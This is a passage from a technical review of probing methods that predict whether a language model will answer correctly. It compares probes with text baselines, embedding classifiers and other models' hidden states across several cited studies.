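The second control, shuffling labels among questions of the same type, also works for correctness probes. It keeps each type's success rate but removes everything else that could predict the label. If a probe trained and tested on the shuffled labels scores nearly as well as the real probe, the real probe mostly detects question type. This control only tests for shortcuts the researcher has identified in advance.

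### A small encoder as the baseline

Seo and colleagues designed a baseline, the Approximate Question-side Effect (AQE), to cover all question-side shortcuts together, including unknown ones. They embed each question with sBERT, a sentence encoder with 22.7 million parameters, and train a small network on the embeddings to predict whether LLaMA-3-8B will answer correctly. The network has the same design as their probe on LLaMA's hidden states, and its score on the test questions is the AQE.

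The method assumes that the encoder recognises topics and question types about as well as LLaMA does. If it does worse, the AQE will be too low. The method also assumes that the encoder stores very few facts, since stored facts would help it predict which questions are answerable and make the AQE too high. Seo and colleagues argue for the second assumption by pointing out that the encoder is about 1/350 the size of LLaMA.

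The encoder's AUROC was 0.83 on ParaRel and between 0.67 and 0.70 on the other five datasets. When Seo and colleagues removed the yes/no and numerical questions from Mintaka and tested on new topics, the AUROC fell only from 0.67 to 0.62. They conclude that some unidentified question-side cues remain. The encoder may also contain some information about which names are famous, and the results don't distinguish between the two explanations.

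Seo and colleagues then subtract the AQE from the probe's AUROC and treat the remainder as the part due to the model's self-awareness. The table gives AUROC multiplied by 100 for two datasets. The Explain dataset consists of requests to describe a person or thing, such as Winston Churchill, so its answers are long.

| Dataset | Test topics | Probe on LLaMA-3-8B | Encoder | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
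| ParaRel | Same as in training | 88.76 | 82.61 | 6.15 |
| ParaRel | New | 70.34 | 57.55 | 12.79 |
| Explain | Same as in training | 84.68 | 69.40 | 15.28 |
| Explain | New | 68.55 | 61.89 | 6.66 |

(For the original version of Mintaka, the published remainder does not match the published AUROCs. These are 77.09 for the probe and 66.67 for the encoder, which leaves 10.42, but the paper gives 8.54.)

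On new topics, the probe's lead over the encoder doubled on ParaRel but fell by more than half on Explain. Seo and colleagues take the ParaRel increase as a sign that probes make more use of model-side information when question-side cues are weaker. But both ParaRel results come from probes trained on the same 15 domains, and only the test questions differ, so the probe's weights cannot have come to rely more on the model's knowledge.

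A score based on the model's output probabilities also predicted correctness better than the probe on the new ParaRel domains. To compute it, Seo and colleagues told the model to answer in one word and averaged the probabilities of its most likely first tokens. The score had an AUROC of 0.73 on the new domains, against 0.70 for the probe, but only 0.69 on the familiar domains, against 0.89 for the probe.

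### Why the remainder is not a share of knowledge

The subtraction assumes that scores add up:

score(question and model) ≈ score(question) + score(model).

The AUROCs of two sources of information don't add up to the AUROC of a probe that uses both. If neither source has any information, each has an AUROC of 0.5, and the sum would be 1, a perfect score. Subtracting 0.5 from each AUROC first fixes that case, but the sum can still be wrong. In the example with 200 questions, question type alone scored 0.25 above chance and the model's own signal scored 0.20 above chance, but a probe with both scored only 0.33 above chance, less than the sum of 0.45. A strong question-side cue already ranks most pairs correctly, which leaves few for a second signal to correct.

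A simple statistical model shows how misleading the remainders can be. Suppose that the scores for right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, that the question-side and model-side signals are independent for right answers and for wrong ones, and that the probe combines them as well as possible. Let z(A) be the point on a standard bell curve with a share A of the area below it, so that z(0.5) = 0. Then the squares add up:

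z(both)² = z(question)² + z(model)².

For ParaRel with familiar topics, z(model)² = 1.214² − 0.939² = 0.592, which corresponds to a model-side signal with an AUROC of 0.78 on its own. For new topics, z(model)² = 0.534² − 0.190² = 0.249, and the AUROC is 0.69. The 6.15-point remainder on familiar topics would therefore reflect a stronger model-side signal than the 12.79-point remainder on new topics. The assumptions are too simplified for these figures to be estimates of the information in LLaMA, but the calculation shows that a larger remainder does not have to mean more model-side information.

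Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes comparing a probe's score with two reference points. The floor is the best score that simple inputs can achieve, and the ceiling is the best score possible with the full input. What matters is the share of the gap that the probe covers:

share = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

Garg tested this on small transformers that combine the results of several simulated studies into one estimate. The right weight for each study depends partly on how much the true effect varies between studies, which the network has to infer. Probes predicted the total weight from the hidden states, and because the data were simulated, Garg could calculate the floor and the ceiling exactly. On a second kind of data, where random error within each study was more important, the probe's R² (the proportion of variation it explains) fell from 0.64 to 0.40, and the gain from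 adding hidden states to the baseline roughly halved. But the ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, and the probe covered 78% of the gap between floor and ceiling on the first data and 82% on the second. The scores fell because the second data contained less to find, not because the network's representation had become worse.

The ceiling for a correctness probe is unknown. If it were 100, Seo and colleagues' probe would close 35% of the gap between the baseline and the ceiling on ParaRel's familiar topics and 30% on the new ones, which again doesn't fit the idea that it uses more model-side information on new topics. Faulty labels in ParaRel probably lower the real ceiling, so these shares are likely too small. Garg also rechecked four well-known probing studies, including one on whether models represent truth, against a floor computed from the text alone. Some claims held up, but the text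 largely explained others.

### Probes and question embeddings on new datasets

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues compared their pre-answer probes, the difference-of-averages directions described earlier, with classifiers that use a much stronger representation of the question. For each question, they obtained a vector of 3,072 numbers from a large OpenAI embedding model. They trained a logistic regression and a set of boosted decision trees on these vectors to predict whether a given model would answer correctly. They trained both the probes and the classifiers on trivia questions from TriviaQA, then tested them on TriviaQA and five other datasets. The table gives the range of AUROCs across six models.

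| Test data | Probe | Logistic regression on embeddings | Trees on embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia (as in training) | 0.73–0.83 | 0.76–0.85 | 0.83–0.90 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.68–0.83 | 0.58–0.72 | 0.52–0.62 |
| Countries of cities | 0.73–0.88 | 0.66–0.71 | 0.61–0.67 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.59–0.77 | 0.57–0.64 | 0.50–0.59 |
| Simple sums | 0.78–0.86 | 0.34–0.53 | 0.38–0.51 |
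| Word problems (GSM8K) | 0.50–0.60 | 0.56–0.60 | 0.53–0.56 |

The trees beat the probe for every model on trivia, the data they were trained on, so there the hidden states gave no advantage over the question alone. On new facts, the probes beat both baselines for all six models on birth years and cities, and for five of the six on medals. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues conclude that the embedding classifiers learned patterns specific to trivia, while the probes detect the model's own competence.

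That reading is plausible, but the probes could also have transferred because they detect familiar names. For one of the models, the correct answers with the highest scores were the birth years of Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein. The study doesn't include a baseline on page views, which would show how much of the advantage depends on fame. It also counted "I don't know" as a wrong answer, and questions that got this reply had some of the lowest probe scores, so part of the AUROC may come from predicting that the model will decline to answer.

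A probe trained on trivia predicted which simple sums a model would get right, but the baselines did not. A count of the digits would have been a better baseline, because long numbers are harder to add. Llama 3.3 70B's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.91 on sums, compared with 0.84 for the probe. On GSM8K, a set of multi-step word problems, the probes were close to chance and no method had an AUROC above 0.60. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues suggest that models represent success at recalling facts and success at reasoning in different directions.

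### Text baselines for mathematics and code

Lugoloobi and colleagues trained their probes on mathematics and programming problems, and these probes did better than the ones transferred from trivia. The table gives AUROCs for six of their settings. The mathematics results are averages over three test sets, and a programming task counts as solved if one of five attempts works.

| Model and task | Linear probe | Word weights | Word count |
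|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, mathematics | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, mathematics | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, low reasoning effort, mathematics | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, high reasoning effort, mathematics | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, programming | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.64 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, programming | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.59 |

The probe usually does best, but the word count beats it in one row and the word weights beat it in another. Its advantage is much larger for the small mathematics model than for the coding models. AIME 2025 makes up a third of each mathematics average but has only 30 problems. GPT-OSS-20B with high effort solved 28 of them, so one of the three AUROCs averaged into its 0.64 was computed with only two wrong answers.

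The programming rows show why the choice of baseline matters. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* uses prompt length as its baseline on 444 LiveCodeBench tasks. It also residualises the hidden state against prompt length, fitting the regressions on the training data only, but this removes only linear effects of length. In Lugoloobi and colleagues' tests on LiveCodeBench, the words of the problem predicted success much better than its length did for three of the models, with AUROCs of 0.83 to 0.86 against 0.59 to 0.64. A probe that beats length on LiveCodeBench may therefore do no better than a classifier given only the words of the problem.

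Lugoloobi and colleagues also used their probes to decide which model should answer a question. They had five options: two models with seven billion parameters, and GPT-OSS-20B at three levels of effort. Each option i had its own probe, which estimated its chance of success p_i on a question x. The router chose the option with the highest value of

p_i(x) − λ c_i,

where c_i is the option's average cost, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and λ sets how much cost matters. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the router matched the 92% accuracy of the best single option at about 70% lower cost. On AIME 2025 it matched the best option's 93% at 37% lower cost. On GSM8K, where all the options did about equally well, it chose a cheap one.

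These savings are useful whether or not the probes detect self-knowledge, because a router needs only a good prediction. On AIME and MATH, the probes beat a published router that uses question embeddings. But Lugoloobi and colleagues don't report a router driven by their own word-weight baseline, so it is unclear how much of the saving requires hidden states. A text baseline would also need less compute, since the probes need every candidate model to read the question first. The savings come from trying many values of λ, while a user would have to choose one in advance.

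### A small model with almost no margin

Kazei reports the clearest case of a baseline that accounts for most of a probe's apparent success. The benchmark has 784 questions on science, history, culture and cinema, some about events after the model's training data ended. Kazei trained four baselines. The first used word weights, the second used eight counts from the question's text, the third added the subject area to those counts, and the fourth also added a label for how well known the fact was, assigned when the questions were written. The table compares the accuracy of the pre-answer probe on Qwen3-1.7B with that of always guessing the most common label and that of the best of the four baselines.

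| Questions | Always predicting the most common label | Best baseline | Probe | Probe's margin over the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 784 | 70.0% | 80.0% | 82.4% | +2.4 points |
| 296 on events before the cutoff | 52.7% | 81.8% | 84.8% | +3.0 points |
| 153 obscure ones among these | 66.7% | 83.0% | 80.5% | −2.5 points |

The probe gains at most three points over the baselines, which is within the variation between test folds. On the obscure questions, eight counts from the text predicted correctness better than the hidden states did. The probe would seem to have learned much more if it were compared only with the most common label, which it beats by 32 points in the middle row.

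In the same test on balanced samples from PopQA, the probe beat the best baseline by 24.9 points for Llama 3.2 3B but only 4.4 points for Qwen3-1.7B. On TriviaQA the margins were 21.3 and 9.6 points. Model size doesn't explain the difference, because the larger Qwen3-4B gained only 5.8 points on PopQA. Kazei suggests this gap comes from a stage in Llama's training that teaches the model to decline questions it tends to answer confidently and wrongly. Llama refuses far more often, and Kazei counted refusals as wrong answers, but Llama's margins were still 20.8 and 17.7 points without them. Llama's probe also kept 81% of its margin over the most common label when tested on a dataset it had not been trained on, while Qwen's lost all of it.

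Kazei doesn't list page views among the baselines' features, although PopQA was built to vary popularity. Word weights can't distinguish a famous name from an obscure one if both appear only once. Some of Llama's margin may therefore reflect familiarity with the subject, and Kazei acknowledges that the four baselines probably underestimate what a general text classifier could do.

Kazei's probes were better at predicting whether a model would refuse or give a wrong answer than at predicting whether its answer was correct. On the 784 questions, their refusal predictions beat the best baseline by 7.4 points for Qwen3-1.7B and 16.3 points for Gemma 2 2B, but only by 2.2 for Llama. Kazei suggests that the model's own computation determines whether it refuses, so its hidden states have to contain that decision. Whether an answer is true depends on the world, and the model need not represent it.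 Consistent with this, pushing Qwen's hidden state towards refusal made nearly all of 30 wrong answers begin with a refusal phrase, though only 30% ended as refusals. Pushing it the other way turned most refusals into wrong answers, not right ones.

### Baselines that are too weak or too strong

A weak baseline makes a probe seem to use information found only in the model's hidden state. Beating a baseline built on the most common label, prompt length or a few word counts shows only that the hidden state contains more information than those inputs do. The remedy is to strengthen the baseline until its score stops rising, and to include any known shortcut in the dataset, such as popularity in PopQA.

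A strong baseline can cause the opposite mistake. A large embedding model is trained on much of the same kind of text as the model under test, so its embeddings may encode which people are famous, which facts are easy to find and even some of the answers. If a baseline built on these embeddings matches the probe, a researcher may wrongly conclude that the hidden states contain no trace of the model's knowledge. The information in the embeddings may partly explain why the trees beat the probes on trivia. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues tested the two only separately, so their results don't show whether adding hidden states to the embeddings would have helped. The problem is greater when the baseline is a probe on another language model.

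There is also a theoretical limit on what beating a baseline can prove. A model computes its hidden state from the question, so the state cannot contain more information about the answer's correctness than the question does, a principle Garg takes from *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*. Given enough examples of the model's right and wrong answers, a sufficiently capable baseline that sees only the question could in principle match any pre-answer probe. The outcome of the comparison therefore depends on how capable the baseline is, and a claim about model-side information has to specify which baseline failed to extract it from the question.

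Garg recommends choosing the baseline based on the scientific question before looking at the probe's score, and using a series of increasingly rich baselines if no single one is the obvious choice. Beating a small encoder like the one Seo and colleagues used is enough to claim that a probe detects more than topic and format. Claiming that only this model's hidden states contain the signal requires beating the strongest text model available, and a tie would be inconclusive.

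## Using another model's hidden states as the control

A probe may outperform a text baseline only because the baseline extracts less information from the question. A second language model of about the same size is a better control, since it can extract roughly as much as the model under test. Researchers give the same questions to models A and B, grade A's answers, and train two probes to predict whether those answers are correct. The own probe uses A's hidden states, and the external probe uses B's.

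B has no access to A's computation, so a probe on B's hidden states can predict A's correctness only from what the question contains and what B knows. If it does as well as a probe on A's states, the comparison gives no evidence that A's states carry private information. If the probe on A's states does better, those states may carry private information, or A may represent questions better than B does. Predicting B's correctness from both models' states helps to tell these apart, because if A represents questions better, its states should also predict B's correctness better than B's own states do.

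External probes also have a practical use. Companies do not release the hidden states of closed models, so *LLM Router* (2026) proposes using an open model's hidden states to predict whether a closed model will answer a question correctly. Such a router depends on information that different models share, and a probe that relies on this shared information is weaker evidence of self-knowledge.

### Two models predicting each other

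Kadavath and colleagues ran an early version of this test on two 12-billion-parameter models with the same architecture. One had trained on four repetitions of a high-quality dataset, the other on a single copy mixed with a larger amount of lower-quality web text. They fine-tuned copies of each model to predict which trivia questions each of the two could answer.

Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, repeated the exercise with newer models and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects. They also fine-tuned whole language models as predictors. These read the question as text, so they are not probes. But a predictor that starts as a copy of Llama processes the question much as Llama does, so it could use private information if Llama had any.

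The table gives the AUROCs for four pairs of models when the predictor saw only the question. The last column averages A's lead over B in predicting whether A's answers are correct and B's lead over A in predicting whether B's are. If one model's hidden states are simply better for predicting both models' correctness, its lead and the other model's deficit largely cancel out in this average.

| Models A and B | A predicts A | B predicts A | B predicts B | A predicts B | Average lead of own model |
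|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kadavath and colleagues' two models | 0.863 | 0.863 | 0.872 | 0.846 | 0.013 |
| Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B | 0.730 | 0.737 | 0.728 | 0.703 | 0.009 |
| Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B | 0.719 | 0.751 | 0.756 | 0.714 | 0.005 |
| Qwen2.5-72B and Llama 3 70B | 0.763 | 0.732 | 0.747 | 0.753 | 0.013 |

All four averages are positive but tiny. Qwen2.5-7B's prediction of its own success appears twice, with AUROCs of 0.730 and 0.719, so a difference of 0.01 can easily arise between runs. Xiao and colleagues conclude that models have little self-knowledge of this kind. Their main comparison uses accuracy, where Llama predicted its own success 69.4% of the time and Qwen predicted Llama's 69.0% of the time. Accuracy could hardly have shown a difference, because Llama answers 66% of the questions correctly, so always predicting success would be 66% accurate. The AUROCs are more informative,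 and they are consistent with a private signal that adds about 0.01.

When the predictors also saw the answer, the average lead turned negative, at −0.014 for Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B and −0.017 for the two largest models. Xiao and colleagues attribute the differences between predictors to strength, since a stronger model knows more of the right answers, but strength should mostly cancel out in these averages. The values are probably negative because a model tends to find its own mistakes plausible when it rereads them. In a further test without fine-tuning, Qwen3-8B was the best of five models at judging every model's answers, but its AUROC was lower for its own answers (0.79) than for those of the other four (0.82 to 0.84).

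### One predictor for many models

Xiao and colleagues then fine-tuned one copy of Qwen3-8B on the graded answers of eight models together, and eight separate copies, each on the graded answers of one model. The shared predictor had a higher AUROC for all eight models, averaging 0.866 against 0.825 on MMLU and 0.901 against 0.869 on TriviaQA. The predictors took both the question and the answer as input.

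Part of this lead comes from the shared predictor getting more training, on about eight times as many answers as each separate one. When Xiao and colleagues let both kinds train until they stopped improving, the lead for Llama 3.1 8B shrank from 0.033 to 0.018.

Other results are harder to explain by training alone. The shared predictor was not trained on any answers from Phi-3-mini or Qwen3-32B, yet it reached AUROCs of 0.876 and 0.877 on them, compared with 0.853 and 0.876 for predictors trained on those models' own records. Removing the answering model's name from the prompt also made little difference, lowering the AUROC from 0.852 to 0.847 in a version of the test where the predictor was given only the question and the chosen option.

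Even without the answer as input, the shared predictor reached 0.781 for Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 0.735 for the predictor trained only on Llama's record. Other models' records therefore helped predict which questions Llama would get right. This fits the idea that language models tend to get the same questions right, a tendency the external-probe test has to take into account.

### Own probes against external probes

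Ashuach and colleagues ran the test with hidden states from Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Each served as the model under test and as a source of hidden states for predicting whether the other two answered correctly. A fourth source was Qwen3-Embedding-8B, an embedding model of similar size that does not answer questions. Of the five datasets, Mintaka (4,000 questions), TriviaQA and HotpotQA (10,000 each) test factual recall, while MATH (10,000 problems) and GSM1K (about 1,000 school problems) test mathematics.

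They asked each model every question once, always taking the most probable next token, and marked the answers. They then fitted the logistic-regression probes described earlier, adding one at the final layer, and used ten-fold cross-validation. The score for a source is its AUROC averaged over the layers. The advantage of the own probe is

advantage = AUROC(own) − AUROC(best external),

where the best external source is whichever of the others scores highest. They also report how much of the distance to a perfect score the own probe closes:

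share of the gap = advantage / (1 − AUROC(best external)).

Reporting the advantage as a share of the gap can make a small difference look larger. Gemma's own probe on TriviaQA has an advantage of 0.018, which is 6.7% of the gap. Ashuach and colleagues summarise their main result as an advantage of about 5%, which is also a share of the gap, not five points of AUROC.

On the full test sets, Gemma's own probe had a small advantage on all three factual datasets, but Llama's and Qwen's own probes did no better than the best external probe. None of the three had an advantage in mathematics.

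### Testing only where the models disagree

Ashuach and colleagues suspected that the full test sets could hide a private signal. Any two of the models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions, and on a somewhat smaller share of MATH questions. If B's hidden states carry a signal about B's own success, an external probe can therefore use it to predict A's success and will usually be right. Gemma's hidden states were usually the best external source on factual questions. Gemma may represent question difficulty better than the other models, or it may have a signal about its own success that also predicts theirs.

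To remove this stand-in, they scored the probes only on questions where one model was right and the other wrong. They still trained the probes on all the questions. Training only on the disagreements would have ruined the comparison, because A is right there whenever B is wrong, so an external probe could learn to reverse B's signal.

The table gives the own probe's advantage in AUROC on all questions and on the disagreements.

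| Model and test questions | Mintaka | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | MATH | GSM1K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, all | 0.017 | 0.018 | 0.021 | −0.006 | −0.025 |
| Gemma, disagreements | 0.023 | 0.034 | 0.025 | −0.010 | −0.035 |
| Llama, all | 0.002 | 0.000 | −0.012 | −0.005 | −0.014 |
| Llama, disagreements | 0.032 | 0.018 | 0.020 | −0.011 | 0.012 |
| Qwen, all | −0.005 | −0.010 | −0.007 | 0.000 | −0.011 |
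| Qwen, disagreements | 0.016 | 0.015 | 0.015 | −0.004 | −0.060 |

On the disagreements, the probe on the model's own hidden states has an advantage of 0.015 to 0.034 in all nine factual tests, and Ashuach and colleagues found each advantage statistically significant. Probes with a hidden layer gave nearly the same results. In mathematics there is still no consistent advantage.

The factual advantage also grows with depth. It is near zero in the early layers, becomes reliably positive somewhere around layers 10 to 15, and is larger in later layers. Ashuach and colleagues take this as a sign that each model retrieves facts from memory gradually, layer by layer. On MATH, the advantage stays near zero at every depth.

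They repeated the experiment with a larger model, Qwen-3-32B, as both a model under test and another external source. Its hidden states should be a harder standard for the smaller models to beat, but adding them left the factual advantages in the table unchanged. The larger model's own advantage on the disagreements was 0.022 on TriviaQA, 0.015 on HotpotQA and zero on Mintaka. When they compared the probes at their best layers instead of averaging over layers, its advantage rose to 0.045 on HotpotQA but fell to 0.012 on TriviaQA, which was no longer significant. The private signal in this model is therefore less consistent than in the smaller ones.

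### What remains when only names and nouns are left

Ashuach and colleagues also tested how much the score of a probe trained on the model's own hidden states depends on the things a question mentions. They extracted the names and nouns from each question, listed them after the words "This text discusses", and gave the model that sentence instead of the question. They then trained probes on the resulting hidden states to predict whether the model had answered the original question correctly.

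Such a list doesn't contain enough information to determine the question, but the probes still kept 75% of their score above chance on TriviaQA, 74% on HotpotQA and 54% on Mintaka. For example, if a probe has an AUROC of 0.75 on full questions, keeping 75% means an AUROC of 0.69. Most of what a pre-answer probe detects on TriviaQA and HotpotQA is therefore available without the full question, and it is probably the model's familiarity with the subject, as in the popularity experiments.

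On MATH the probes kept 76%, probably because words such as "eigenvalue" indicate a problem's topic and therefore its difficulty. On GSM1K the AUROC fell to about 0.49. The nouns in a school problem about savings accounts don't indicate how many steps the solution takes.

The test does not show whether the names and nouns are familiar to all the models or only to the model under test, because Ashuach and colleagues ran the stripped sentences only through that model. Training external probes on the same sentences and scoring them on the disagreements would show whether the factual advantage comes from familiarity with particular names.

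### Why the advantage may be too large

An external probe, which uses model B's hidden states, can predict model A's success by detecting B's success. Scoring only the questions where exactly one model is right removes this benefit, but it also penalizes the external probe for detecting B's success. Suppose that, of 100 questions, both models get 40 right, both get 40 wrong, and each alone gets another 10 right. An external probe that perfectly detects only B's success has an AUROC of 0.80 for predicting A's success on all 100 questions. On the 20 disagreements its AUROC is 0, because A is wrong whenever B is right. A probe on A's own hidden states that guesses at random has an AUROC of 0.5 on those 20 questions, so it appears to have a large advantage even though it contains no information about A.

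Real external probes detect B's success only faintly, so the effect is much smaller, but in the same direction. Part of the advantage can come from the external probe being misled. This part could be up to about half of the advantage if the two models' private signals are equally strong.

Lu (2026) found a similar reversal in a different setting in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*. Lu selected cases where a model's own judgement of its answer conflicted with the truth. In these cases, directions fitted to separate correct from incorrect answers often ranked wrong answers that the model judged correct above right answers that it judged incorrect. The directions had come to follow the model's judgement because it usually matches the truth in ordinary data.

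The AUROCs behind Ashuach and colleagues' results are consistent with this concern. Dividing the advantage by the share of the gap and subtracting the result from 1 gives the AUROC of the best external probe. On the factual disagreements, this is roughly 0.48 to 0.56, compared with about 0.50 to 0.57 for the probe on the model's own hidden states. For Gemma on HotpotQA and Llama on TriviaQA, the model's own probe is close to 0.50, so nearly all of its advantage comes from the external probe doing slightly worse than guessing.

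Ashuach and colleagues respond to a related objection, that the questions on which models disagree are near the edge of what they know, and a model's own probe may just do better on hard questions. They argue that both kinds of probe would then lose about as much on the disagreements, whereas external probes get substantially worse and own probes keep an advantage. But both kinds lose a great deal. On TriviaQA, Gemma's own probe falls from about 0.75 on all questions to about 0.53 on the disagreements, and the best external probe falls from about 0.73 to 0.50. We would also expect the external probe's slightly larger loss if it is following the other model's success. They therefore don't answer the objection that the choice of questions puts external probes at a disadvantage.

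The growth of the advantage with depth is also inconclusive. If retrieval builds up through A's layers, it builds up through B's too, and would mislead the external probe more in later layers.

Two points support a real private signal. First, the external probe can be misled in this way only if B's hidden states contain information about B's own success, so the objection reduces the size of the signal but assumes that models have one. Second, the external sources included an embedding model, which gives no right or wrong answers that could mislead a probe. The own probes beat it by at least the margins in the table, and they also had a small advantage over it on the full factual test sets. However, the embedding model may represent the questions less well, which would give the own probes an advantage for a different reason.

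A signal found only in the model's own hidden states may still not be about whether its answer is true. Ashuach and colleagues counted an answer as right if it contained an accepted form of the reference answer, so refusals counted as wrong. They also cut factual answers off after 32 tokens, which penalises a model that begins with a long introduction. A model's hidden state may reveal that it is about to refuse or ramble, while another model's would not. Kazei found that refusals are easier to predict than correct answers, which makes this a serious possibility.

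A fairer test would use a third model, C. When only one of A and B answers a question correctly, C's result matches exactly one of theirs. If it matches A's about as often as B's, C's own success neither helps nor hurts an external probe on C's hidden states. Ashuach and colleagues had three models and could have scored them this way. Anyone running the test should also report the own probe's AUROC on these questions next to its advantage over the external probe, since an advantage over a misled probe means little if the own probe is at 0.5.

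### Why the result in mathematics is firmer

The same bias makes the negative result in mathematics more convincing. Selecting disagreements favours the own probe, yet its advantage on MATH was −0.010 for Gemma, −0.011 for Llama and −0.004 for Qwen. Each pair of models had 2,500 to 3,000 disagreements. An AUROC based on that many typically varies by only about 0.01 by chance, so a private signal as large as the largest ones on factual questions would probably have been detectable. Choosing the best of several external probes works slightly against the own probe, but the effect should be small with so many questions.

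The AUROCs behind the MATH figures support the same conclusion. On the disagreements, probes trained on a model's own hidden states score roughly 0.66 for Gemma, 0.55 for Qwen and 0.4 for Llama, and the best external probe is within about 0.01 of each. Some property of the problems still predicts which model will succeed (or, for Llama, misleads the probe), but the other models' hidden states contain it too.

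GSM1K adds little to this because it has only 142 to 216 disagreements per pair, few enough for an AUROC to vary by about 0.05 by chance. The own probe's advantage on GSM1K ranged from −0.060 to 0.012, and adding Qwen-3-32B as an external source changed Gemma's advantage from −0.035 to −0.133.

According to *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026), most positive results on predicting the outcome of reasoning don't control for difficulty, so the result on MATH casts doubt on them. That result also weakens the conclusions of Lugoloobi and colleagues, who did not try external probes, though it may not apply to their mathematics-specialized or reasoning models.

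The result on MATH applies only to the hidden state at the end of the problem. At that point the model has not started its solution, so the state may contain no information about a mistake it will make later. A private signal could still appear while the model is writing the solution. Testing for one requires comparing the model's correct and incorrect attempts at the same problem.

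## Comparing right and wrong answers to the same question

A language model usually samples each token from the probabilities it computes, so it can answer a question correctly on one attempt and wrongly on the next. Both attempts have the same topic, format, difficulty and answer key, so a probe that ranks the right attempt above the wrong one must be detecting something that differs between them. This comparison rules out all shortcuts that depend only on the question, including ones that nobody has identified.

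Researchers sample several answers to each question, grade them, and keep the questions that have at least one right and one wrong answer. They train the probe on other questions. The combined score is the share of all pairs of right and wrong answers to the same question in which the probe scores the right answer higher. This weights each question by its number of pairs, as in the comparison of answers of equal length. Random guessing would score 0.5 on average.

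### Why ordinary AUROC misses this

An ordinary AUROC compares all right answers with all wrong ones. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* splits it into two parts:

AUROC = λ × AUROC within questions + (1 − λ) × AUROC between questions,

where λ is the share of right-wrong pairs that come from the same question. Most studies of probes have one answer per question, so λ is 0 and even a very high AUROC contains no comparison between attempts.

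Sampling more answers barely changes this. Suppose a model gives two right and two wrong answers to each of 100 questions. Of the 200 × 200 = 40,000 pairs of a right and a wrong answer, only 400 come from the same question, so λ is 1%. A probe that ranked those 400 correctly and the rest at random would have an AUROC of 0.505. The within-question score therefore has to be computed separately.

A pre-answer probe always scores exactly 0.5 within questions. It is applied before any attempt begins, so it gives every attempt at a question the same score and every pair is a tie. Even a probe that perfectly predicted the model's success rate on each question would score 0.5, so this result is not evidence against the probe. The test becomes informative once the attempts differ, which can take several tokens if the model tends to open with the same words.

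### Difficulty in long reasoning

Several studies report that hidden states predict whether a reasoning model will succeed, with AUROCs of 0.79 to 0.95, in some cases after only four tokens. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* tests whether problem difficulty could produce such figures. It scores each of 192,315 attempts by DeepSeek-R1 at 91,573 mathematics problems by the success rate of the other attempts at the same problem, without using the text or the hidden states. For 92% of the problems there was only one other attempt. The score's AUROC was 0.873. On 64 graduate-level science questions, with 256 attempts each by Llama-3.3-70B, the same kind of score had an AUROC of 0.917.

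(This score can't serve as a baseline within a question. If three of four attempts succeed, the others' success rate is 2/3 for each right attempt and 3/3 for the wrong one, so the wrong attempt always ranks higher and the within-question AUROC is 0.)

The researcher then reconstructed a published result using a public dataset of 256 attempts by R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a seven-billion-parameter reasoning model, at each of 128 competition problems. They ran these texts through a compressed copy of the model to get the hidden states. A probe reading them after four tokens had an AUROC of 0.849 across problems, close to the 0.84 in the original study. The researcher next scored the same probe within each of the 22 problems that had enough right and wrong attempts. These problems contained 94% of all failures. The AUROC was 0.496 (95% interval 0.466 to 0.527), and it was indistinguishable from chance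 at all ten points tested between 4 and 512 tokens.

The score across problems also fell quickly, to 0.586 after 16 tokens and about 0.55 from 32 tokens on. According to the researcher, the hidden state just after the prompt still carries information about the problem, which fades as the model writes. This would also explain why probes work well before the first token but poorly a few sentences later.

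A probe trained across problems may overlook a weak signal that separates attempts at the same problem, because difficulty is an easier cue to learn. To check, the researcher subtracted each problem's average hidden state before training, which removes difficulty from the input. The resulting probe was at chance after four tokens (0.490). It reached 0.556 after 32 tokens, with an interval from 0.522 to 0.588, and stayed between 0.52 and 0.54 after that. The hidden states therefore contain a small signal about the individual attempt.

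With a separate probe for each of the 22 problems, the signal was strongest in three, where AUROCs were 0.78 to 0.92 after four tokens. These three problems contained only 84 of the 2,178 failures. In two of them, the failed attempts were a sixth to a quarter as long as the successful ones, because the model had answered without reasoning. Problems that the model failed more than 200 times out of 256 showed no such signal.

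The result covers one small model, mathematics, and the first 512 tokens. The paper leaves open whether probes do better right after the model writes an intermediate answer.

### A signal that survives, and a text reader that matches it

Kirin found a clearer within-question signal in Ouro-RLTT, a model with 2.6 billion parameters that runs its 48 layers four times for each token. Each question lists some facts and rules, followed by a statement that the model must label as true, false or unknown. The probe read the first 48 tokens of answers that had not stated a conclusion by that point.

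On the first 599 questions, the probe had an AUROC of 0.758, while a baseline using the model's confidence in its own tokens had 0.515. Kirin then generated 1,164 new questions that needed longer proofs and gave the baseline six more facts, which were the length of the prompt, the number of proof steps, the numbers of variables, facts and rules, and which option was correct. This baseline reached 0.681 and the probe 0.683. Together they reached 0.734, a gain of 0.053 over the baseline, but the interval for that gain ran from −0.006 to 0.109. Kirin included the correct option because the hidden states contained it, but this makes the baseline unusually generous, since nobody knows the correct option for a new question.

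The probe did no better than a description of the question when comparing answers across questions, but it did better when comparing answers to the same question. On the second set, it ranked the right answer higher in 74% of 73 held-out pairs, compared with 52% for the baseline. The table gives the probe's results for all of Kirin's within-question tests.

| Questions | Pairs | Right answer ranked higher | 95% interval |
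|---|---|---|---|
| Logic, first set | 209 | 68% | 60–76% |
| Logic, second set, held-out pairs | 73 | 74% | 64–83% |
| Logic, second set, all pairs | 237 | 71% | 65–77% |
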